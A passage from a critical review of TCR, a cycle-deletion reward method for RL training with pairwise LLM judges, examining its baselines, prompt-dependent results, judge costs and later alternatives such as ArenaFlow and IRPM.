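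The other alternatives are harder to interpret. Elo ratings depend on the order of the updates, and extra passes don't fix this. In a three-way cycle with a step size of 32, each comparison keeps moving the ratings by about 17 points, so they never meet the program's convergence test. After the final pass, one response is rated well below the other two only because of the update order.

Two other baselines have errors in their published pseudocode. The Rank Centrality pseudocode moves the random walk from winners to losers, which is backwards and would give the worst responses the highest rewards. The Plackett–Luce baseline, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for pairs, takes the logarithm of a strength that becomes zero for any response without a win. The experiments may have used correct code, but a developer who copied either procedure as printed would reproduce its error.

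### Changing the prompt, the judge and the group size

The main result also depends on the judge's instructions. The text of the revision attributes the 52.9 to the prompt with five weighted criteria, but another table in the same paper gives TCR 51.8 ± 0.9 with that prompt and 52.9 ± 1.1 with the prompt without detailed criteria. The two scores therefore seem to come from different set-ups, and the text names the wrong prompt.

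The original paper compared three kinds of reward under four prompts, using peak scores from two runs.

| Instructions to the judge | Cycle rate | Win rates | Elo | With deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weighted criteria; prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| No detailed criteria; prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Four ordered criteria; tie only in exceptional cases | 5.7% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
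| The same four criteria; tie whenever in doubt | 2.3% | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

Deletion came first under every prompt. If the three methods were equally good and the runs were independent, this would happen about 1% of the time, so it is some evidence for deletion. Its lead over win rates ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 points. The main results in both versions use the score from the prompt with the largest lead.

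The main table of the original paper lists scores of 51.4 for win rates, 51.8 for Elo and 52.7 with deletion. Each is that method's best score in the table above, but the first two come from the cautious prompt and the third from the prompt without detailed criteria. The main table therefore seems to compare the methods using the best prompt for each, which treats them equally but doesn't show what deletion adds when the prompt stays the same.

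Deletion scored 0.6 points higher than win rates both with the prompt that produced the most cycles and with the prompt that produced the fewest. If removing cycles caused the gains, they should have been larger for prompts that produced more cycles. Four prompts are too few to establish a pattern, especially when comparing peak scores. But the cautious prompt is also the one that encourages ties, so its gain fits the explanation based on counting losses.

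In the original paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues also varied the judge. Across three judges, deletion beat win rates by an average of 1.30 points. The gain was 2.27 points with Qwen3-14B and averaged about 0.8 with the other two. Scores varied between judges by 0.7 points with deletion and 2.47 with win rates. The researchers conclude that deletion helps most with weaker judges. This is plausible, since weaker judges make more errors, but one low score for win rates could produce the same pattern.

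In a test with four to seven responses per prompt, TCR beat win rates at every size, and both methods did best with six. Cycles should become much more common as groups grow. A judge that produces cycles in 6% of groups of four would produce them in about 28% of groups of seven if its errors were independent. If deletion caused TCR's advantage, that advantage should also have grown with group size, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues report only that it varied.

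The WritingBench results are also mixed. With the larger policy, deletion outscored win rates by 0.01 in the original paper and by 0.12 in the revision. With the smaller policy, deletion scored slightly lower than win rates in both versions.

A better experiment would train on net wins with and without exact deletion, using the same prompt and treatment of ties, and at least a dozen seeds. It would also record what share of training groups contained a cycle. If that share is small, most updates are the same under both methods, and a large difference in final scores would be hard to attribute to deletion.

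### The cost of the judge's calls

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the deletion heuristic takes less than a millisecond per group, while the judge takes 1 to 10 seconds to compare all the pairs. With eight responses per prompt, one pass through 1,000 prompts requires 28,000 judge calls, or 56,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

A developer who already runs all these comparisons can add deletion with negligible extra computation. But deletion is a poor reason to start collecting them, because its measured benefit over net wins is small and the extra calls take a lot of computation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who developed ArenaRL, use win rates from all pairs as the gold standard for judging schedules that need fewer comparisons, but consider comparing all pairs impractical during training with large groups.

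### Later methods

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of TCR. Later methods mostly collect fewer comparisons or use contradictory ones without repairing them.

*ArenaFlow* (2026), a method for training agents, adopts ArenaRL's seeded bracket and evenly spaced rewards. It standardizes the rewards and uses them as the starting point for assigning credit within each attempt. With eight attempts, the advantages always run from 1.53 to −1.53, even if all eight are equally good. The bracket therefore has the same weakness as deletion in a three-way cycle, because it gives the policy a full-strength ranking even when the judge has no clear preference.

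Comparing each response with a single anchor also avoids visible cycles. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes one such method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, which picks a random response from the group as the anchor and compares the others with it. The number of judge calls then grows linearly with group size rather than quadratically.

*IRPM* (2026) moves the comparisons out of the policy's training loop. It uses preference pairs to train a reward model that scores each response separately, so eight responses need eight scores, and those scores can't form a cycle. Contradictions in the pairs can still affect the reward model, but the developer has time to clean them up beforehand.

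The weighted Bradley–Terry fit that Wu and colleagues use keeps contradictory verdicts but can still break a three-way cycle. If the judge strongly prefers A to B, clearly prefers B to C and only slightly prefers C to A, the fit ranks A highest, because A's win counts three times and its loss once. Unweighted deletion ignores these strengths, so the choice of which verdict to drop would be arbitrary.

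None of these papers tests whether deleting cycles would improve its own method. Yang and colleagues trained one policy in their Tournament-GRPO experiments on win rates from all 28 pairs. Those comparisons would have been enough to run TCR, but their baselines used only separate scores and win rates computed without removing cycles.
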